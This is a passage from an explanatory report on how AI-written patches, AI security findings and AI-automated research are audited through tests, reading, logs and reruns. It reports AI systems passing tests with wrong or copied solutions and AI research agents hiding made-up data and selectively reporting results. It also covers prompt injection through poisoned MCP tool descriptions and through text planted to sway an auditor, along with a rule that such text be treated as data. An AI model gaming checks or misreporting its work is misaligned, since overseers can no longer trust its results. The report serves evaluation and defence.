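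The number of attempts also matters. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that, for older repair programs, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. An agent that revises its patch until the tests pass is searching in a similar way and may stop at a wrong patch. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the tests an agent could use while it worked from those held back for the final assessment.

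### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how maintainers judge patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and decided whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed.

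The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had already merged all of them. A maintainer's rejection is therefore not ground truth either. METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model scored 50% if the maintainers would merge its patches for 34% of the issues.

On this adjusted scale, the models' merge scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

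The reasons for rejection matter here, because a badly written patch can still work. METR asked the maintainers to choose between three:

- The patch did not fix the issue properly or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two suggest that the tests passed faulty code. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional problems in its passing patches. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in that area.

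METR also had maintainers rate how close each patch was to being mergeable. Human patches averaged about 90% of the way, which suggests that many of their rejections were over finishing touches. Finishing touches don't seem to explain most of the gap between the AI models' test scores and maintainers' judgments. When METR counted every test-passing patch rated more than 80% of the way there, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

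METR had loaded the patches into old versions of the projects, where continuous integration (the automatic checks that normally run on every proposed change) no longer worked. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed a set of tests but had no tests of their own to run, so their objections about whether the code worked are unconfirmed.

Each model also got only one attempt at an issue, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now over a year old.

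Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests the same idea in a different way and has more recent scores. It grades patches on correctness and design, using criteria like those maintainers use, and gives zero to any patch that fails a criterion marked as blocking. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The tasks differ from METR's, so these scores don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

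### Correct patches that fail

METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject correct code. Maintainers looked at a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI found many more such cases when it looked at the tasks that models kept failing.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by paying software engineers to remove flawed tasks from a larger benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave a much worse assessment and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation.

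| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 flagged by an automated filter |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138, or 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 in a separate review by AI agents and a researcher |
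| Share of all tasks | At least 16% | 34% or 27% |

The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified was overly strict tests, which affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks. One issue asked for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue. A patch that makes the requested change with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

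In another 18.8%, the tests enforced requirements that the task description left out. For example, one change to a SymPy function fixed three issues, but the benchmark based its description on only one of them. The tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them. A task whose tests were too weak would be easy to pass and would seldom have entered the sample, so this audit could provide little evidence about such tests.

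The SWE-Bench Pro audit looked for weak tests. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at each task. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks in working copies of the projects, where they could read files and run tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Engineers reviewed the same tasks separately and named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

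OpenAI also found misleading instructions. In one task, the description called for one space at the start of a line but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

The best model reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI considers only about 70% of the tasks sound, so the model must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied solutions from a project's history. Ugare and Chandra blocked this kind of copying in their experiments.

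A model can also pass a test by reproducing an answer from its training data. In SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing that test was better evidence of what was in the model's training data than of its ability to solve the issue.

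### Replies to the audits

OpenAI did not name a successor to SWE-Bench Pro, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write themselves instead of collecting tasks from old projects. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its overall finding on SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot recalculate old scores on the sound tasks or check OpenAI's judgements. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of an audit like OpenAI's, a list of the hidden requirements and a second score for any cleaner subset of the benchmark.

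Other audits also found serious problems. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed, though the company was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE. In October 2026, *SWEPatchTest* used a model to grade the quality of both benchmarks' tests, followed by a manual review of the results. It kept 461 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. Its standard was high, so not every dropped task is broken.

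The difference probably comes from how Datacurve made the tests. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, with hand-written checks of what the program visibly does rather than how the code does it. A patch like the ones that failed because they lacked `get_annotation` could pass such checks.

### What reading and running each find

Tests miss behaviour that nobody thought to check, but a careful reader may notice it. Wang and colleagues give an example from SymPy, which has a safeguard against creating points with imaginary coordinates. When users switched off automatic evaluation, the safeguard also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). An agent's patch skipped the safeguard whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the benchmark's tests, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates.

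Wang and colleagues had to read the code that the safeguard depends on to see the mistake. The function that extracts the imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true for any coordinates. The official fix corrected that cause, while the agent's patch only hid the symptom. Tests can also miss partial fixes and unrequested changes, and tests of behaviour rarely detect code that is merely hard to maintain.

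Running the code tests what readers assume, such as which function a name refers to, how a library behaves or whether two parts of a program fit together. One Django issue required the code to save users' session data in an older format under a certain setting. An agent's encoder for this format passed the benchmark's tests. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of Django's tests, one failed, apparently because the encoder was incompatible with Django's existing decoder. A reader could easily assume that the two would match.

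One line of code confirms the SymPy finding. It tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off, which raises an error with the official fix but not with the agent's patch. The project can keep that line as a test and run it on every later change.

But neither reading the code nor running it can show what the program should do when nobody has decided. In 13 of the 77 patches Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent handled situations that the official fix did not, for example by adding a safety check. Such a check might make the program more robust, or it might reject something users need, and only the project's maintainers can decide whether they want it.

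## What source code shows and hides in security audits

A program can contain a bug for years without anyone being able to exploit it. An auditor who suspects a security flaw therefore has to find out whether the flaw exists, whether an attacker could trigger it, and how much damage that would do where people run the software. Reading the source code can often settle whether the flaw exists, but showing that an attacker could trigger it usually requires running the program. The damage also depends on how people have configured the software, which the code and a test copy may not show.

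*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that processes video for many online services. In 2003, a developer wrote a decoder that used one number to mean "no value yet", but a very unusual video could produce that number as a real value. The mistake became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. For the next 16 years, neither human reviewers nor fuzzers found that such a video could crash the program.

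Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, found the flaw. An attacker could trigger it, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because it would be hard to turn the crash into anything worse.

### A loop of reading and running

Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview each project's source code and a working copy of the program, cut off from the internet, and essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one, and separate agents then started on the most promising files.

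Each agent read the code, formed a suspicion about a possible flaw, and ran the program to test it. If the program didn't behave as expected, the agent revised its suspicion and tried again, adding debugging code where that helped. It then either reported a flaw, with steps to reproduce it, or said it had found nothing. A final agent read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

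The search takes many attempts. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

This loop works only if the agent can tell when a run has gone wrong. For memory errors, it can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program and stops it when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. No one needs a specification to recognize these errors, or other crashes, as bugs. Carlini and colleagues report that they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real.

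A faulty permission does not itself cause a crash or memory error. For example, a clinic's website may run normally while showing one patient's records to another. An agent can test for this by logging in as one patient and requesting another's file, but it has to know who is allowed to see which records. That rule may be in the code, a manual or a database's settings, or nobody may have written it down.

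Tools that mainly read source code have a weaker record on whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI detectors on 222 known flaws. They found an average of 21% of the flaws in C and C++ projects and 34% of those in Java projects. The researchers also ran the detectors and two conventional scanners on 24 active projects, where about 85% of the warnings from even the best tool were false. The most common cause of false warnings was inadequate tracking of data from one function to the next. The detectors used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old.

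More recent models also had trouble when they could only read the code. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, describes a test with two of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Five models received each of the two faulty files eight times, making 80 attempts in all. A model named the right function as its main finding in only three of them.

Most of the models did much better when given only the faulty function, although one described the OpenBSD flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was safe. This test doesn't isolate the benefit of running code, because Mythos Preview was also a stronger model and Anthropic had made many more attempts with it.

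Turning a crash into a working attack is a further step. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of the 250 attempts, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. But the test ran without the browser's sandbox and other protections, so a success did not mean an attacker could take over an ordinary user's computer.

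Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the jump in developing attacks was real, putting Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws in practice because, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the review, spending on the search had surged along with the number of published flaws. The model may therefore not account for all of the increase.

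### How many findings held up

By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software, gives results for 1,752 of these. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, tried to reproduce each flaw and reassessed its severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

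Of the model's findings, 165 were invalid and another 493 were real but less serious than the model had claimed. It overstated severity about three times as often as it reported a flaw that didn't exist.

The model's severity ratings had looked better in April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers gave exactly the same rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May, only 69% of the valid findings were still rated high or critical, even though this measure ignored drops from critical to high. The first 198 cases may have been clearer.

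Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard, which now includes findings by newer models. As of November 2, the models had found 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities of all severities. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid.

That rate may not hold for the other 31,590. Echo, a software supply chain company, had already warned about the May figures that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security. The firms may have received the best candidates first.

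Anthropic counts a finding as "valid" if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers don't plan to fix it. They may leave it unfixed because attackers can't normally reach the code, or because the software was never meant to withstand that kind of attack.

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. No outside firm had checked 3,225 of those flaws before they were reported.

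In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked the company to slow down, so the low number of patches doesn't mean that the other flaws are unimportant.

### Why severity is hard to judge from code

Echo also compared the model's severity ratings with the published ones for 27 flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The published ratings came from the software's maintainers and from independent scoring:

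| Severity | Rated by Mythos Preview | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 27 ratings differed, and the model's was too high in 13 of those. The exception was a flaw in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. These flaws were among the first to be published, so they may not be typical of the rest.

One of the eight critical ratings was for a flaw in Temporal, a system that coordinates long-running tasks and divides them into separate areas called namespaces. Mythos Preview reported that an attacker could control tasks across namespaces. According to Help Net Security, Temporal's maintainers gave the flaw a low score of 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would have to control a namespace that already held a privileged internal credential, and could then affect only known tasks.

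Another was for MinIO, which stores files across a group of servers. The flaw lets someone read files outside the storage area, but only if they hold the root credential for the whole group, which presumably gives them wide access already. The advisory, copied in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), rates the flaw moderate. Vulners, another database, lists three successive ratings: critical from Claude, high from an outside security firm and medium from MinIO's maintainers.

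Anthropic has outside firms reproduce each flaw before they rate it, which makes this firm's rating informative. If the firm did so here, it had a working demonstration and still rated the flaw higher than the maintainers did. A tester can create a root credential on a test copy and show that the flaw works, but this doesn't show who holds that credential in a real company.

The maintainers' ratings aren't ground truth either. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, and they have to rate the risk to a typical installation. That risk is higher for a company that has given MinIO's root credential to dozens of its programs.

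An organisation that runs the software itself can investigate further. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the internet company used Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. About 50 agents work at a time. Each looks for one kind of flaw in one part of the code, and can compile and run programs to test suspected flaws. A separate agent then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding.

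When the flaw is in a shared library, additional agents check, for each of the company's projects that use the library, whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw from outside. Cloudflare considers this the most important stage. It also found that the model did better when asked separately whether the code was flawed and whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

Tracing a flaw this way involves only reading code, so an auditor can sometimes tell whether an attacker could trigger it without a live test. But the auditor needs the surrounding code. An outside auditor who has only the library can't see which private programs use it or what they pass to it.

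### What curl's maintainers received

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes a May 2026 scan of curl's code by someone with access to Mythos Preview. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

Curl's security team spent several hours on the five reported vulnerabilities and accepted one, at low severity. They considered another an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms, because curl's documentation already describes those shortcomings. A reader who checked both the documentation and the code could have ruled them out without running anything.

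According to the report's description of its method, "confirmed" meant that a suspicion had held up when the model inspected the source code again. Nobody had reproduced the findings.

Curl is a hard test because people have examined it thoroughly. In the eight to ten months before the scan, other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. The Mythos scan also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, but that AI tools in general find flaws much better than older code analyzers do.

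Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a larger batch. OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that sign up for it. On November 5, 2026, it sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities, this time with code for reproducing them. It rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. The team reached these initial verdicts:

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
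|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's own figures. The code had a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), close to the share of valid findings Anthropic reported in May. But the maintainers considered only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities. A project can therefore receive mostly accurate reports, few of which matter for security.

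In this batch, 80% of the vulnerability reports turned out to describe ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026. Part of the difference may be that curl had become stricter about what it calls a low-severity vulnerability.

Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. Fixing them still improves curl but takes a lot of work. The reports were long, most of the suggested patches needed further effort, and 11 of the bugs were still waiting when he wrote. He suggests curl may reconsider participating if later batches are equally trivial.

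### Checking AI-written applications on their live sites

Maintainers of a library like curl can only guess at many of the ways people use it. An auditor can more easily check how a website's code is used, by comparing the code with the running site.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 web applications written almost entirely by AI agents, all with public source code and a working public site. Two AI agents each read the code of every application twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. The four audits per application produced 11,150 reports in total. After merging duplicates and checking that AI had introduced each flaw, the researchers were left with 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities.

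Another agent then checked whether a user's input could reach each suspected flaw and looked for protections along that path. It also tried to build a harmless request that would reveal the flaw on the live site. This stage left 1,287 candidates. Two authors independently examined the reports, the code and the sites, and kept only the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

About 56% of the distinct findings from code were supported. That rate is much better than that of the detectors in Li and colleagues' study, but an owner would still get nearly as many unsupported warnings as supported ones. At least one vulnerability remained in 182 of the 200 applications.

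Some of these flaws are easy to recognise in the source. In one application, the login code has a comment reminding the programmer to add password verification, followed by code that logs the user in without checking a password. A crash detector would not report this, but anyone who reads the comment can see that the check is missing.

Other flaws depend on settings outside the program. Deng and colleagues mention an earlier vulnerability in sites built with Lovable, a service that creates applications from written descriptions. The databases behind these sites had inadequate rules about who could read each row, so strangers could access users' data without logging in. An auditor who reads only the website's code may be unable to check those rules, but a request to the live site can show whether they work.

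Deng and colleagues also checked whether they had missed any flaws. Two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results, and everything they found was already on the list. This suggests the original search was thorough, though 20 applications is a small sample.

The severity ratings are less certain. Using a standard scheme, 66% of the vulnerabilities were rated high or critical based on what was visible of each site, without the owners' knowledge of what data was at stake or who held which credentials. Given what happened with Temporal and MinIO, some owners might reasonably give lower ratings.

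### Auditing software that contains an AI agent

An AI agent is harder to audit from its code than an ordinary website, because a language model selects which tools to use while the program is running. The code may contain a function that can run any command, but an auditor can't tell from the function alone whether an attacker could get the model to call it, or whether a safeguard elsewhere would stop the call.

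*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines reading an agent's source code with running the agent. The system first maps the agent's components from its source code and settings, then marks known or suspected weaknesses and any safeguards on the map. It looks for paths that start where outsiders can supply text and end in dangerous operations, such as running commands. For each path, it builds a realistic conversation of up to five turns and checks whether the agent does something it shouldn't.

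In five widely used coding agents, AgentLens found 70 such paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Lv and colleagues also compared it with two other tools. AgentFuzz sends test messages to a running agent, while Agent Audit only reads code and configuration files. The researchers pooled the findings from all three tools and counted those that held up under manual inspection:

| Program | AgentFuzz (mainly running) | Agent Audit (reading) | AgentLens (both) |
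|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Combining reading and running worked best on both programs, but neither method alone consistently came second. On Aider, none of the 30 test messages AgentFuzz generated reached a dangerous operation. Agent Audit produced many false alarms, such as flagging dummy keys in Langflow's test files as real credentials.

Lv and colleagues developed AgentLens themselves, and two programs are too few to establish how large its advantage is. They also tested it on 20 known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw, and it found 15 with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two of the 20 on its own, so the procedure around the model mattered.

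Triggering a flaw in an agent doesn't show how serious the flaw is either. In two of the team's 12 published vulnerabilities, a project's coding guidelines led an agent to write unsafe database code. How much this matters depends on who can edit those guidelines and whether anyone reviews the code before using it.

### Reading a tool server's code or calling its tools

Many agents get their tools from separate programs, called servers, that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to files, databases and other services. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with a written description of each. The agent's model uses these descriptions to choose which tools to call.

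*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the Chinese technology company Tencent that can audit such servers in two ways. If the source code is available, an AI auditor follows data through the program and looks for problems such as stored passwords or a way for outsiders to run commands. If it has only the address of a live server, it reads the tool descriptions, calls the tools and examines the responses.

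As with other software, a few test calls can miss a dangerous branch of code that is visible in the source. But the source generally can't show whether a particular server lets people in without a password, which a visitor to the live server can find out by trying.

An auditor can look for one of the main risks, a *poisoned* tool description, without the source code. A poisoned description contains hidden instructions meant to mislead the agent's model. Anyone who connects to the server can read the description, so auditing the live system partly involves reading.

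An auditor testing a live server sends suspicious requests itself, so a suspicious request in the log is not evidence of a problem. Yang and colleagues at Tencent instruct their auditor to judge only the response. For example, an attempt to extract a database counts as a finding only if the reply includes the database's contents. A tool that only repeats the attacker's text doesn't count.

Both source files and server replies can contain text meant to influence the verdict, such as an instruction to ignore a problem or end the scan. The Tencent system instructs its model to treat all such text as data and prevents the auditor from reading files outside the project.

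Yang and colleagues don't measure how many flaws each method catches, so their work supports using both for different questions but can't show how much the second adds. They do report results for a related task that relies on reading alone, which is auditing *skills* for malicious content. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent new abilities. The auditor reads a skill without running it, which avoids triggering any harmful code.

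On Tencent's own benchmark, the auditor caught 99.7% of the bad skills when it used Claude Opus 4.6 and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the good ones. With GPT-5.5, it caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 18.7%. Reading probably works well here because much of the evidence is in the package itself. For example, if a skill described as a document formatter contains code that sends private keys to a stranger's server, the auditor can find the mismatch by reading the package.

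### What a demand for proof leaves out

Maintainers who receive too many weak reports could insist on a working demonstration of each flaw. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that tries to produce these demonstrations automatically. Korda and Evron tested it on eight open-source projects, including WordPress and the cryptographic library OpenSSL.

OpenAnt first uses conventional analysis to set aside functions that outside input can't reach, which reduced the 64,132 functions in these projects to 2,281. A language model then reads the remaining functions and flags possible vulnerabilities. Next, the model must mentally simulate an attack through a browser, without server access or administrator credentials, and identify a victim other than the attacker. This step still only involves reasoning about code, but it cut the findings from 376 to 190.

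These restrictions address the kind of mistake that Mythos Preview made with MinIO, where the attacker would have needed the root credential. But they are too broad for a company that worries about dishonest employees, which would want to know about flaws that someone with a password can use.

For each of the 190 findings, a model then wrote a test and a temporary environment to run it in. These were the results:

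| Result of the test | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | 144 |
| Inconclusive | 24 |
| Not reproduced | 13 |
| Test failed to run properly | 8 |
| Blocked | 1 |

The whole evaluation cost $1,461, or about $10 for each reproduced finding. A reproduced finding is much stronger evidence than a suspicion. But a model wrote both the tests and the environments, and each test reported its own result, so a badly designed test could report a success that wouldn't occur in a real installation.

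A project that accepted only reproduced findings would discard the other 46. In 14 of those, the attack was blocked or didn't work, which is some evidence that the flaw isn't exploitable. In the remaining 32, the test was inconclusive or didn't run properly, so nobody had really tested those findings.

The losses would also fall unevenly. OpenAnt reproduced 16 of 18 findings in a group of file-access flaws, but only two of six in which an attacker could overload a system. Korda and Evron explain that flaws that depend on precise timing or several services working together are hard to recreate in a small temporary environment, and they accept that some real vulnerabilities will therefore remain unconfirmed. Semgrep makes the same point about keeping only the flaws for which a model can write a working attack.

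An auditor can report untested findings as unconfirmed instead of dropping them, but someone still has to review them. Cloudflare deliberately has its agents over-report because it is examining its own code and has later stages that filter out the noise. A volunteer maintainer with 45 new reports and no such system has good reason to ask for a demonstration first.

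## Auditing research from the paper, the logs or a rerun

A journal editor usually receives only a paper. An auditor may also get the code and the experiment logs, and sometimes the means to rerun the experiments. Research is a good field for comparing these kinds of evidence because auditors can judge the same project from each.

### What a paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, which was to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. In some runs they secretly flipped 20% of the labels in the test data. Even a perfect method then scores about 80%, because it disagrees with the flipped labels. In two of ten such runs,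 The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100%.

In those runs, the system had used a small sample of the data or made up new data, but it had not looked at the test answers. It did not always disclose the sampling or the made-up data in the paper. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its 20 runs and left it out of the paper both times.

Selective reporting is even harder to see in a paper, because the paper leaves out the results that weren't selected. Someone who tries many methods and reports only the one with the best test score will overstate how well it works. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, after swapping the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, and never chose it when the scores were in their original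 order.

They then tested whether a model could detect four kinds of fault. For each kind they collected 200 projects, half of them with the fault. Data leakage (letting test data into training) and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project from the paper alone, and again from the paper, logs and code:

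| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

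With the paper alone, the model did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. Adding the logs and code helped a lot, but the model still flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 22% of the model's flags would be right with the logs and code, compared with 11% with the paper alone.

The study's design may partly explain the gap. The researchers created leakage by editing a project's code and logs, and if they left the paper unchanged, nobody could have found the leakage by reading it. They also gave the model the logs and code together and never reran anything, so their figures can't show whether the logs or the code helped more, or what a rerun would have added.

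An auditor can sometimes detect invented results from the paper alone. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) compared 976 language-processing papers that GPT-4o wrote with invented results to 1,012 real ones. It used a language model to measure how predictable the headings and digits in each table were. In the fakes, the headings looked conventional but the digits were unusually unpredictable for that kind of table. Given one fake paper and one real one, the best classifier gave the fake the higher risk score 98.7% of the time, or 88.3% when a newer model, GPT-5.2, had written the fakes. Three PhD students who looked at 50 individual tables scored 66% on the same measure.

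This method checks for numbers that nobody measured, so it would probably pass a real experiment with leaked test data, because the measurements are real. Dong cites a study by Son and others on mistakes in genuine manuscripts, in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors serious enough to need a published correction, and at most 6.1% of any model's findings were right. Giving models the code helps, but the best models still detected only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code in a study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych, which Dong also cites.

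### Tracing a number to its source

Dong ran three studies on scientific work besides the study of short Python programs described earlier. The study of reported results separates reading, checking records and rerunning more cleanly than Luo and colleagues could.

Each test item was a small package containing a program, its inputs, a script to run it, the log of the run, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Dong started with 74 sound packages and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the log, the results file and the report no longer agreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong number into all three.

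Every report gave the source file and passage for each number, and a conventional program checked the number against that passage. This check flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the sound ones. It missed all 25 packages that were wrong throughout, because the numbers in their reports matched the false ones in their files.

GPT-5.6 Terra read each package four times and flagged 23 of those 25. It usually worked out from the program and inputs what the answer should have been. One report gave 1000 for a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the model calculated that it should be 1. Two of the 23 flags relied on incorrect calculations.

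The model did this without running anything, so reading can catch a false result that all the records support. But the programs were short and returned at most ten numbers. Dong does not think the result shows that hand calculation would work on larger projects, and recommends executing the code for those.

A rerun should have caught all 74 faulty copies, since none of them reported what the program really returns, but it missed four. The comparison ignored tiny differences because computers round their results slightly differently. When the right answer is almost zero, a wrong answer a thousand times larger can still be close enough to pass, and the comparison accepted it. In two of the four cases, the output was zero apart from rounding. A rerun therefore also needs an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether a result is correct, and the default tolerance used here didn't suit those numbers.

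### False alarms that were true

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sound packages. Dong checked these flags and found that eight were correct. According to the reports in seven packages, the program ran on the inputs in a particular file, but the inputs were actually written into the command. Two packages, including one of those seven, labelled a quantity as having no unit although the program's documentation gave one. The other four flags were mistaken, including one for a syntax error that did not exist.

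The apparent false-positive rate was thus 16%, but the model flagged only four of the 74 packages, or about 5%, by mistake. In an earlier pilot, the model had correctly objected that no file in the package performed the run that the report described, and Dong added the script. Only models judged which flags were correct, so a human referee might count a few differently.

In the study of scientific code, the fault was in the assignment. Dong used SciCode, a collection of research problems broken into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists. The auditor saw no tests. It read 81 defective and 150 correct steps eight times each, under two descriptions of the task:

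| What the task named as the work to be judged | Defective steps flagged | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole research problem | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The one step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

The programs were identical, but with the broader description, the auditor sometimes complained that a single step did not solve the whole problem, which was true but irrelevant. Stating the task properly removed nearly half of the false alarms, though it may also have reduced recall. Some of the remaining 36% may be real faults. An independent audit of SciCode by Hu and others found contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions, so the labels are not fully reliable in either direction.

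### Faults in the data

An analysis can match its code and still be wrong because the data were bad. Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows each from four public tables on concrete, aircraft-wing noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Half the samples were clean, and each of the rest had one of seven faults, such as mixed units, duplicated rows or two swapped columns.

A conventional program, written in advance from each table's description, flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and no clean ones. The model flagged 65 faulty samples and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty samples, so the model added 20 that the program missed.

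In 18 of those 20, the model identified the real fault. In one case, the table gave a material's mean atomic radius as 1.6 picometres, although the radii of its atoms differed by up to 135 picometres. The model argued that this was impossible. Dong had converted the mean to ångströms, which are 100 times larger. It would be hard to write a rule in advance for every such relationship, but a reader who knows what the columns mean can notice when one is broken.

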